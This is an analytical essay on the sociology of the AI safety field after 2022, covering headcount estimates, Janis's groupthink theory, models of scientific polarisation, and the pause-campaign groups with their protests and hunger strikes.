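# Factional fragmentation in AI safety: did growth reduce groupthink or divide it?

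## How the field grew after 2022, and what groupthink means

The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations that work mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, through research, policy or campaigning. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. People in the field now speak of separate camps, meaning sets of people who share a strategy, mostly talk to one another and look like a group to outsiders. Groupthink is the poor collective judgement that arises when members of a close group hold back doubts to preserve agreement. Growth could have reduced it by putting people who disagree into the same groups. It could also have split one close circle into several, each as uniform as the original.

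Four camps matter most here. Pause campaigners, such as PauseAI, want to halt development of more capable AI, either now or until developers meet set conditions. Safety researchers at frontier companies (those that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) try to make those models safe while their employers build them. Governance specialists work on the laws, standards and institutions that constrain developers. A small group works on agent foundations, which is theoretical research into what goals, agency and reasoning are. They hope their results will hold for any powerful AI, not only current models.

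### Counting the field

80,000 Hours takes its recent figures from Stephen McAleese. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, which count part-time work as fractions of full-time posts) in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese repeated the count in September 2025 and found about 600 and 500. The total nearly tripled, from about 400 to 1,100. Technical research doubled, while non-technical work grew fivefold, from a quarter of the field to 45%.

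The starting point was uncertain. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also estimated a total of 400 people, three quarters of them in technical work, but with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000.

McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to list organisations, noting when each one began and what kind of work it did. McAleese then estimated how many people at each organisation worked on safety, using its staff page, LinkedIn entries and published output, and called these estimates intuitive guesses. The 2025 lists included about 70 technical organisations and a little under 50 non-technical ones.

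Readers thought the lists' guesses of 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI were too low; one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese had included only teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and agreed that this could miss many staff who do safety work some of the time. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, counted 18 people there where the list had 10, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. Other guesses were too high. A member of a Cambridge institute listed at 25 FTEs thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks in question.

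To draw a growth curve from 2010 onwards, McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had as many staff as it did in 2025, so the curve includes Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research then, while the curve shows about 50, and McAleese accepted the correction. The curve's growth rates, 21% a year for technical FTEs and about 30% for non-technical ones, therefore deserve little weight.

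This flaw does not affect the comparison of 400 with 1,100, which uses two separate counts. That comparison has a different weakness, because the second list was broader than the first. Organisations that existed by the end of 2022 account for nearly 300 of the roughly 490 non-technical FTEs on the 2025 list as McAleese first published it. Some have surely hired since, but it is hard to believe that they employed only 100 people in total in 2022. If they and their technical counterparts had already been their present size in 2022, the field would have grown by about 1.6 times, and the non-technical share would have risen only from 42% to 44%. The true figures lie between these lower bounds and the headline figures.

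Other evidence suggests that the mix did change, though by less than fivefold. McAleese found 45 researchers who used the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. More than half of the FTEs in advocacy are at organisations that started in 2023 or later. The government bodies on the list, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, also started in that period.

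Sorting the 2025 lists by McAleese's own categories gives a rough idea of how large each camp is.

| Group on the 2025 lists | Approximate FTEs |
|---|---|
| Technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 |
| Agent foundations organisations | 8 |
| All other technical organisations | 500 |
| Advocacy organisations, including campaigners for a pause | 80 |
| Governance organisations | 230 |
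| Other non-technical work, such as policy research and forecasting | 180 |

The boundaries are loose, and some people in the last row would call themselves governance specialists. Even so, the largest group, technical researchers at universities, nonprofits, start-ups and government institutes, belongs to none of the four camps. Conclusions about the camps don't cover these researchers unless otherwise stated.

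The number of published safety papers has risen more steeply than staff numbers. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract, and found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The fastest growth, from 160 to 580, came between 2023 and 2024. Only 37 of the 2,182 safety papers across all six years concerned agent foundations, but that camp publishes much of its work on internet forums, so conference papers are a poor measure of its output.

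There is no full recount for 2026, but partial figures suggest that McAleese's total of 1,100 is too low. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, work full-time in safety. They alone would make up most of McAleese's total. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the number of safety staff at the leading companies and remarked that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson meant this as a complaint, but a full flight carries a few hundred people, well above the 90 in the table. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that the number of people working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend) is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands.

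Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. A June 2026 forum post, *PSA*, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and that most of the field does evaluations, risk assessment, policy and other indirect work. A researcher who replied also counted attempts to align present models, and so put direct alignment work at a few hundred people. The balance may also be shifting back towards research. Two training organisations cited by 80,000 Hours expect about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 other fellows.

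### Janis's model of groupthink

The writer William H. Whyte coined "groupthink" in 1952, but Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, developed the theory in a 1971 article and a 1972 book. Janis wanted to know how able and well-informed advisers had arrived at decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which a force of exiles backed by the United States failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. He concluded that the advisers' search for agreement had overridden a realistic appraisal of the alternatives. Janis argued in *Groupthink* that a group with defined roles and a tradition of critical inquiry could make better decisions than any member alone. He thought groupthink was a danger when members worked closely together, shared the same values and faced a crisis.

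Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes the model as a causal chain that starts with cohesion, which is how strongly members are tied to a group and want to stay in it. Moderate to high cohesion is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. The second condition is a structural fault. Janis listed four: the group is insulated from outsiders, its leader is not impartial, it has no norms requiring methodical procedures, or its members share a similar social background and ideology. The third condition is a stressful situation, such as a severe threat with little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's, or a recent failure that has damaged members' confidence. According to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, high cohesion leads to groupthink only when at least one of the other two conditions is present, and a cohesive group whose norms encourage dissent will probably avoid it.

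These conditions produce eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, take the group's morality for granted, explain away warnings and hold stereotyped views of opponents. They censor their own doubts, read silence as consent, press dissenters to conform, and sometimes shield the group from unwelcome information. As a result, the group considers few options, does not revisit the risks of its preferred plan, makes little use of experts and prepares no fallback. Janis required the whole sequence for a diagnosis of groupthink, but many later writers have applied the word to groups that decided badly and showed only a few of the symptoms.

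### What later tests found

Janis worked from historical cases. The review *Alive and Well after 25 Years* observed that such cases have mostly served to develop the theory. They cannot easily test it, because an analyst who knows that a decision ended in disaster will tend to find faults in the meetings that led to it. Experiments have supported the model less, especially the role it gives to cohesion.

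Aldag cites a 1977 laboratory study by Matie Flowers, who suggested no longer treating cohesiveness as a critical variable. In a 1986 study by Moorhead and Montanari, more cohesive groups showed less self-censorship and more dissent, the reverse of what Janis predicted. Won-Woo Park reviewed the 16 empirical studies that existed by 1990 and, according to Montgomery College, found none with a significant main effect of cohesiveness. Park then tested 23 of the model's predictions in a single experiment, published in 2000. Two predictions held up, and seven relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction.

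Aldag has criticised the theory for decades and selects the evidence accordingly. Other researchers report more mixed results. A 1984 laboratory test, also titled *Groupthink*, varied group cohesiveness and the quality of decision procedures. Highly cohesive groups without adequate procedures tended to make the poorest decisions, as Janis would expect, while groups of intermediate cohesiveness tended to make the best. This pattern emerged only after the experimenters redrew their categories of cohesiveness, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction confirmed at the first attempt. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, judged the experimental support for the theory weak overall, but they did get groups to make poor decisions by combining cohesion with a threat to members' self-esteem. Choi and Kim (1999) also found earlier work mixed. In their summary,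 closed leadership, in which the leader states a preference early, and external threat, particularly time pressure, appear to promote groupthink, but the effect of cohesion is "still inconclusive".

Cohesion may do harm when combined with threat or poor procedure, but there is little reason to think it does harm alone. This matters for AI safety because the most obvious effect of growth is to reduce cohesion, since a thousand people cannot know one another as well as fifty can. If cohesion were the main cause of groupthink, growth would reduce groupthink almost automatically. Experimental evidence suggests that cohesion is not the main cause, so a less cohesive field could keep making the same errors.

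Cohesion is also easy to confuse with homogeneity, which is how alike a group's members are in background or opinion. A lifeboat crew whose members have different jobs, vote for different parties and argue about everything is still cohesive if none of them would want to leave. Two hundred actuaries who took the same degree, read the same journals and hold the same views on risk are homogeneous, but they have no cohesion if they have never met. Janis treated homogeneity as one of several structural faults and cohesion as the precondition for groupthink.

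Growth can change the two separately. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, surveyed several hundred people in AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, over 60% named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path. Newcomers who pass through the same few courses and fellowships may be strangers and still have read the same material. This could lead them to think alike, though the survey does not establish that they do.

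### From a committee to a field

Janis studied small groups whose members met in person, often under a single leader, and had to agree on a course of action. The AI safety field has no chair or agenda, its members work for more than a hundred organisations, and it never makes a joint decision that could end in a fiasco. Aldag emphasises that Janis meant the model for highly stressful decisions, where severe threat and often a deadline make careful thought difficult, and did not claim that it applied elsewhere. Montgomery College suggests that shared opinion in a large natural community, such as a political movement, may owe more to the confirmation bias of individual members than to group deliberation. Applied strictly, the model fits a company's safety team deciding whether to approve a release, or the board of a campaign group, but not the field as a whole.

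Several parts of the concept of groupthink still apply, including insulation, which can be measured. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom at twelve conferences and found that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with other safety specialists. They measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of present harms such as discrimination, so the figure doesn't show how far apart the camps within AI safety are. The separation is also incomplete, since about half of the researchers in the network had a record that mixed the two subjects.

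Social pressure can also work without a meeting. Ahmed and colleagues studied the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and described close-knit networks with their own jargon. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which summarises their work, draws attention to the heavy reliance on trust and reputation and to the risk of an intellectual monoculture. Where reputation decides who gets a job or a grant, people may keep quiet about their doubts even when no leader is present to disapprove. It is less certain that findings about threat apply to the field. People who expect AI to become dangerous within a few years live with a sense of danger and urgency, but results from a short laboratory task may not transfer to a fear that lasts for years.

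The most widely applicable part of Janis's groupthink model predates him. In 1932 the psychologist Richard Schanck described groups in which each member who disagrees with the prevailing view stays silent, believing they are alone. Such a misjudged consensus, in which members are wrong about what most of the others privately think, can arise in a committee of eight or a profession of thousands. Researchers can test for it by asking people what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe, then comparing the answers.

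Janis also proposed remedies. Leaders should withhold their own opinion at first, members should take turns as devil's advocate, outside experts should attend, and the organisation should assign several independent groups to the same problem. President Kennedy did much of this during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he stayed away from some meetings and split his advisers into subgroups. A field divided into camps somewhat resembles Janis's independent groups, but Kennedy's subgroups all worked on one question and reported to the same president.

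## Four answers to whether growth reduced groupthink

Like Kennedy's subgroups, camps can improve the judgement of the whole if they think independently and still learn from one another. There are four main answers to whether growth gave AI safety such camps. The first, *splitting*, is that growth turned one close circle into several, each as uniform as the old one. The second, *mixing*, is that people with different training and employers joined every camp, so views vary within each. The third, *copying*, is that newcomers took the same courses and fellowships, relied on the same funders, and came out with the old views. The fourth, *labelling*, is that the camps are mostly names, since opinions differ along many axes, and that talk of sides helps to create the camps.

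Writers have defended the copying and labelling answers in print, though those who defended labelling were writing about a related dispute. The cases for splitting and mixing come from scattered remarks, one set of interviews and theoretical models of how groups learn.

### Splitting into uniform circles

Someone who disagrees with everyone else in a field of fifty people has to argue or leave, but in a field of a thousand they can often join a camp that already agrees with them. A company researcher who decides that development should stop can move to a campaign group, and a campaigner who loses faith in protest can go into policy work. Each move makes both camps more uniform, because a dissenter leaves one and joins another that shares their view. Growth makes these moves easier by giving each camp enough people to have its own jobs and meetings.

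The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a reason to expect groups of like-minded people to drift further apart. He argued that discussion within such a group, which he calls enclave deliberation, tends to leave members with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. They also want the others to think well of them, so those who find they are less committed than the rest tend to adjust their views. A safety team whose members each lean slightly towards trusting their employer could finish a long discussion trusting it more than any of them did before. A more extreme view is not always worse, and Sunstein also saw a use for enclaves, since unpopular ideas can develop there that would get no hearing in a larger group.

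Sunstein's account depends on discussion being one-sided, but *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models a community that divides even though all its members want the truth and share their evidence with everyone.

The community has between 2 and 20 researchers, who choose between two treatments. The old treatment works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, but the researchers know only that its success rate is either slightly higher or slightly lower than the old one's. Each researcher has a credence, which is the probability they assign to the new treatment being better. Those with a credence above 0.5 try the new treatment on a batch of patients and report the results to everyone. The others use the old treatment and learn nothing new from it, because everyone already knows its success rate.

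If researchers trust all the reports fully and update their credences by Bayes' rule, the community always ends in agreement, usually on the right answer. O'Connor and Weatherall then added mistrust. Researchers cannot directly observe how reliable a colleague is, so they go by whether the colleague has reached conclusions that look correct to them. The further apart two people's credences are, the less weight each gives to the other's results. The rule simplifies to:

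new credence = p + (1 − m × d) × (q − p)

Here p is the listener's current credence, and q is the credence they would have if they fully trusted the report. d is the gap between the two researchers' credences, and m sets how quickly trust falls as that gap widens. Once m × d reaches 1, the listener ignores the report.

Suppose that m is 2, and that the new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time. An optimist has a credence of 0.6 in the higher rate, and a sceptic 0.3. The optimist tries the treatment on ten patients and it works for seven, which raises the optimist's credence to 0.88. With full trust, the sceptic's would rise to 0.68, enough to start using the treatment. But the gap between them is 0.3, so m × d is 0.6, and the sceptic moves only 40% of that distance, to 0.45. Both have moved in the right direction, but the gap has grown to 0.43, so the sceptic will move only 14% of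 the way after the next report.

A more doubtful colleague, starting at 0.2, would reach only 0.27. That leaves a gap of 0.61, too wide for the colleague to trust the optimist's evidence. Unless the optimist loses confidence, the optimist's later results will not affect this colleague, who will keep using the old treatment and never collect evidence that might show it to be worse.

Across all of O'Connor and Weatherall's settings, half of the simulated communities divided permanently, 40% agreed on the truth and 10% agreed on the wrong answer. These shares depend on which settings the modellers chose. The finding that stronger mistrust caused more division, and left more people with the false belief, is more reliable. With m at 1, communities always agreed in the end but took two or three times as long. Larger communities were slightly more likely to divide, but this is weak evidence that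 growth creates camps, because the modellers counted a single lasting holdout as a division.

They had in mind the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Physicians who all want to help patients, and who can read the same studies, disagree about whether the infection can outlast a short course of antibiotics, and each side discounts the other's data. Campaigners and company researchers who fear the same catastrophe could divide in a similar way, without bad faith on either side.

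The model supports only part of the splitting answer. It explains how camps can stay apart, but its believers end up more uniform than its sceptics. The believers all become nearly certain, while the sceptics keep whatever credence they had when they stopped listening. The model also leaves out dishonest or biased sources, and O'Connor and Weatherall accept that discounting evidence makes sense when such sources exist, as with tobacco-funded research. A campaigner who discounts a safety test because the developer paid for it is considering the developer's incentives, and may be right to do so.

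### When separation helps

Splitting would not necessarily make the field's judgement worse. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used an earlier version of the same model, which did not include mistrust, to show that a group can learn too fast.

In Zollman's example, four researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two above one half try it, and both get mildly discouraging results, which has a 16% chance of happening even though the treatment is better. If all four see both results, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so the group permanently abandons the treatment. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

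Zollman then simulated larger groups. Researchers in a ring, who each saw only their two neighbours' results, found the truth more often than researchers who saw everything, but took longer. Misleading chance results influenced only nearby researchers at first, which gave someone time to correct them. Groups of six did best with few links, as long as good results could still reach everyone. In four of the five most reliable networks of that size, removing any link would have cut the network in two.

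Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this benefit shrinks when the gap between treatments widens or the group grows. Zollman had compared a treatment that works 50% of the time with one that works 50.1% of the time. With six researchers, the ring's advantage fell to about two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 53%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the truth and the fully connected group did so 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

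Limited communication helps mainly small groups with hard questions and little data. AI safety is no longer small, though its questions are hard and clear evidence about future systems is scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that a real community can tell which of the simulated situations it is in, and they advise against cutting links between researchers. They do accept Zollman's more general idea of transient diversity, a period in which researchers disagree about which theory is right and so keep testing several. To achieve this, they prefer that researchers spend some time testing options they do not currently favour.

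*Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) reached a related result with a different model, in which people want both to act correctly and to coordinate with those close to them. When information travels fast, everyone moves toward whatever currently works best, and too few people keep experimenting for the group to adapt when conditions change. A camp that keeps an unfashionable approach may therefore help the field, as long as its results reach other camps and its members would eventually drop the approach if it failed.

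### Mixing inside camps

The case for mixing starts with newcomers' different backgrounds. A governance team with a former civil servant, a lawyer and a machine-learning engineer should notice more kinds of mistake than three people who met at the same university club. Members who previously worked for different employers are also less likely to share professional loyalties. In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, larger communities usually found the right answer whether their members had few links or many, because they collected more evidence. Growth could help in the same way if newcomers bring their own evidence and experience.

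*Big Picture AI Safety*, which draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, comes closest to direct support. The interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected. Seven people accepted, to some degree, the familiar story that an AI system with the wrong goals takes control of the world. Two explicitly disagreed with it, and some put more weight on slower dangers, such as extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, and four expected something quite different.

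The interviewees also disagreed about what the field had done wrong. Some thought it was a mistake to support the leading AI companies, and some thought it was a mistake to call for a pause. But others complained that the field was insular and had too little independent thought. They were well placed to judge, so their complaints are evidence against mixing.

These interviews show that experts disagreed in 2023, when the field was already growing, but not that growth was the reason. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential safety organisation that several interviewees criticised. The results are not sorted by camp, and there was no earlier round to compare them with.

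### Copying the old views

Ahmed and colleagues made the fullest published case for copying in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that several overlapping communities have merged into a single "epistemic community", one that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. These communities grew up around effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future) and the study of threats to human survival. In their account, the merged community is held together by its forums, career advice, research and competitions.

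Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of computing. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and chooses a career based on what people say there. Later the student builds language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. The student has moved from university to industry but still relies on the same sources of information. If this is typical, counting employers will exaggerate how varied the field is. Ahmed and colleagues think the community gains influence as its members spread through industry, academia and policy organisations.

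Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds money and personal relationships to the explanation, and warns of a bubble in which people could mistake groupthink for truth. The publication discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of the work it criticises. One of its examples is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called misguided and attributed to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in language processing complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. But Transformer also reported that Google DeepMind had just pulled back from some of this work, so at least one large employer was willing to go against the trend.

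Newcomers could copy old views without any pressure to conform. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then say aloud which colour they think is more common in the bag. The first person says red. The second draws two blues and one red, but reasons that the first drew at least two reds. Their combined draws therefore contain at least as many reds as blues, so the second person also says red. A third person with the same draw would say red too. Soon each new announcement adds very little information, and a long line of people can agree on the wrong colour even though their combined draws favoured the right one.

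Economists call this an information cascade. In laboratory tests, groups failed to use all the information their members had, much as the theory predicts. But some people ignored what others had said and went by their own draw, which helped those after them. In AI safety, a newcomer who adopts a respected researcher's estimate of the risk may be acting sensibly. But if most newcomers do so, the agreement of a thousand people is hardly better evidence than that of the first few dozen.

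Copying is a more convincing explanation for the field's shared premises than for its strategy. Some people who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic have joined the companies building it, while others campaign to stop those companies. Ahmed and colleagues focused on what members have in common because they wanted to describe the community as a whole. Some of the agreement may also come from selection, since people who don't believe the danger is real rarely apply for jobs in AI safety.

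### Camps as labels

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) defends the labelling answer for the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. That divide became more visible in March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but some researchers who also worked on the societal risks of AI objected that it drew attention away from harms the industry was already causing.

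Bristow and colleagues reply that opinion is too varied to sort into two sides. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are a serious danger, and how much anyone can steer the technology. Positions on these questions may correlate somewhat, but many people hold combinations that fit neither stereotype. Each side also includes people with different political and demographic identities.

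Bristow and colleagues also explain how talk of sides could make the sides real. When people sort themselves into exclusive groups, fewer of them act as "surprising validators" by publicly agreeing with the other side or disagreeing with their own. Members then know their opponents mainly by stereotype, and a misjudged consensus of the kind Schanck described can develop. They warn that the stereotypes could become self-fulfilling. The sides evidently had some influence already, because Bristow and colleagues thought the subject sensitive enough to withhold some references and the names of everyone who had commented on drafts.

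They did not study camps inside AI safety, but the argument applies easily to them, and some readers made a similar objection when the physicist Max Tegmark divided AI safety into two camps. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) supports the argument with a second model, in which researchers consider two unrelated questions and trust depends on agreement about both. In one version, half the community starts out certain of one answer to the first question and half certain of the opposite, while opinions on the second question are random. As mistrust increases, the community becomes more likely to divide on the second question too, and the two divisions match more often than they would by chance. With strong mistrust, four factions form, one for each combination of answers.

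Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the first question could instead represent any fixed identity that affects trust, such as a political party. If "company researcher" and "pause campaigner" work as identities of this kind, the two groups could come to disagree about interpretability or open models, although neither label implies a position on them. The labels would then no longer be mere labels, and the field would end up in much the same state as under splitting.

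Camp names within AI safety also describe real differences. A person either works for a frontier company or does not, and someone with subtle views about a pause still has to decide whether to sign a petition for one. Even in their own example, Bristow and colleagues think the two sides have a basic disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control.

### How to tell the answers apart

Two measures distinguish most of the answers: within-camp variety, which is how much people in the same camp differ in their views, and between-camp variety, which is how far apart the average views of different camps are. Splitting implies little variety within camps and a lot between them, while copying implies little of either, at least on basic premises.

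Mixing and labelling both imply that views vary widely within camps, so finding this in a survey would not show which is right. If mixing is right, the variety should have grown as newcomers arrived, and much of it should come from people who trained outside the field's usual programmes. If labelling is right, the variety could have been there from the start, and a person's camp should be a poor guide to their views on most questions.

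A field with varied views can still have groupthink, because people may disagree in private and say nothing. How camps treat their dissenters is therefore a separate test. Joint statements are a weaker test, since people who agree on very little can sign the same vague text. More than one of the four answers can also be right, because newcomers might copy the field's premises about risk and still split over strategy.

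| Answer | Within-camp variety | Ties across camps | Treatment of dissenters | Joint statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Low | Few, and weakening | Pressure to conform or change camp | Rare; each camp issues its own |
| Mixing | High, and rising with growth | Many, through varied careers | Open argument; dissenters stay | Possible, with disagreement inside each camp over signing |
| Copying | Low, with similar premises in every camp | Many, through shared training and funders | Tolerance on tactics, little hearing on premises | Easy on the danger itself |
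| Labelling | High, with much overlap between camps | Many, unless people take the labels to heart | Tolerance, unless labels become tests of loyalty | Signatories change with the issue |

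## Campaigners for a pause

Two months after the open letter of March 2023, the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht to campaign for a pause. Its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). By its own figures, PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. By mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Its leaders warned that it would run out of money in October 2026 and said it needed $300,000 a year to survive. Because PauseAI relies heavily on volunteers, the roughly 80 full-time equivalents in advocacy on McAleese's list understate the size of this camp.

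Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who previously worked on wild animal welfare, runs PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI despite its name. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an admiring account of its conference in Washington, describes a lobbying workshop, meetings with Congressional offices and a protest outside the Capitol. PauseAI's British branch also lobbies politicians. More than 60 of them signed its August 2025 open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

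Two other groups use different methods. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls it the most radical of the groups. In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two other members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, which began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, runs advertising campaigns and lobbies legislators instead of holding demonstrations. It has persuaded British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

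Protests were small at first. Elmore said in 2024 that people who really understood AI safety tended not to like protesting. In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London in what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest yet. Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos* that in July hundreds marched between the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These crowds did not all hold the same views. PauseAI organised the London march with groups that campaign against present harms from AI.

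### The argument for public pressure

PauseAI's leaders think the field already has good policy proposals. They describe an imaginary member of the European Parliament who gets an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk, believes most of it and does nothing. Acting would mean a fight with an industry that her government wants to attract, and none of her constituents has ever written to her about AI. If hundreds of them had been writing for six months, she could have risked acting on the same briefing. PauseAI reports that a real member told it at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 that she agreed with the campaigners but needed more public support.

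Campaigners want a binding international treaty, since a pause by one company or country would leave the others racing. PauseAI's leaders think a treaty requires visible public support, political will in several major powers, and a movement ready to act when a shocking event makes politicians willing to listen. They see it as their job to build these, but they would also need experts to agree that a pause was the responsible course, and policy organisations to prepare the rules and ways to check compliance.

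Their argument also assumes a misjudged consensus like the one Schanck described, in which many people worry about AI but keep quiet. A politician or senior professional who speaks up alone and is wrong takes all the blame, but would take hardly any if everyone else had been wrong too. A visible movement would lower that risk, and each person who spoke up would make it easier for the next.

Yet PauseAI's structure could produce the same problem among its members. Its leaders believe a mass movement has to unite behind one simple demand, although they regard a pause as a means to an end and say they would support a better means if one appeared. Local chapters may add to the central organisation's positions but not contradict them, and the organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. This is sensible for a campaign, but a member who thinks a pause is probably wise makes the same public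 demand as one who is certain of it, so the camp's uniform message is poor evidence of what its members privately think.

### Objections from the rest of the field

Critics on the field's forums have accused campaigners of overconfidence. One compared people who put the chance of catastrophe above 90% with those who are sure that AI will go brilliantly, and wished that PauseAI were less certain about both the danger and the remedy. Defenders replied that most supporters probably hold lower estimates, and that nobody needs to be 90% sure of disaster to want a pause. They asked what chance of death the critic would accept in return for a possible utopia. These replies address the charge about the danger better than the one about the remedy, because a pause could fail or backfire however great the danger is. For example, some critics expect that a pause would push AI research into secret military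 programmes.

Another complaint is that PauseAI makes loose claims. Its website proposed that governments approve every training run above a certain size, such as one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It also proposed prohibiting models likely to score above 86% on a standard test of knowledge unless their makers could guarantee they were safe. Critics pointed out that a hobbyist could train a model with one billion parameters, and that many harmless models had already scored above 86%. A defender thought the page was out of date.

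PauseAI US had to correct its description of a protest that included a demand about military work. Mikhail Samin, a critic within the field, wanted the community to have ways of preventing such unilateral action. Elmore replied in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that she had made an honest mistake, had tried hard to fix it, and would have an employee check all future communications.

The writer Anton Leicht raised a broader objection in September 2025. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes his warning that a popular movement would expose serious organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters" and fill the policy debate with unworkable proposals. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report on AI and social movements for the research group Social Change Lab, thinks such critics underestimate the public. She cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads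 to demand home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, but Social Change Lab credits them with drawing attention that helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Rogers accepts that violence can discredit a whole movement. The comparison may not hold, because a pause would cost a powerful industry far more than home insulation would cost anyone.

The fear of association became more concrete on 10 April 2026, when someone firebombed the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and pointed out that the suspect had never held a role in the group or attended one of its events. It also argued that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Nirit Weiss-Blatt,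 a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even when it doesn't call for violence. One case cannot show whether such groups restrain more people than they radicalise.

Some of the reluctance to support the campaigners does not come from disagreement with them. One supporter admitted on a forum to feeling silly about defending PauseAI US, because people in the field gain status from research and long policy reports but not from protests. The supporter suspected that many others felt the same. If so, some of the field's coolness towards protest comes from people keeping quiet to protect their standing.

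### Law-breaking and hunger strikes

PauseAI and PauseAI US forbid illegal action. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* presents the opposing argument that when an industry profits from a technology, researchers and campaigners can warn about it for years and be ignored, so people eventually turn to sit-ins and blockades. A hunger strike is legal, but it also divides people because it tries to pressure a company after argument has failed.

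Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025. Michaël Trazzi followed outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, and a third man also took part, according to The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Trazzi had been to a brief PauseAI protest and told Transformer that campaigners had to put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". Yet he made a moderate demand in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, asking Hassabis to declare that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi stopped after a week and Reichstadter after 30 days. Neither company had responded, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

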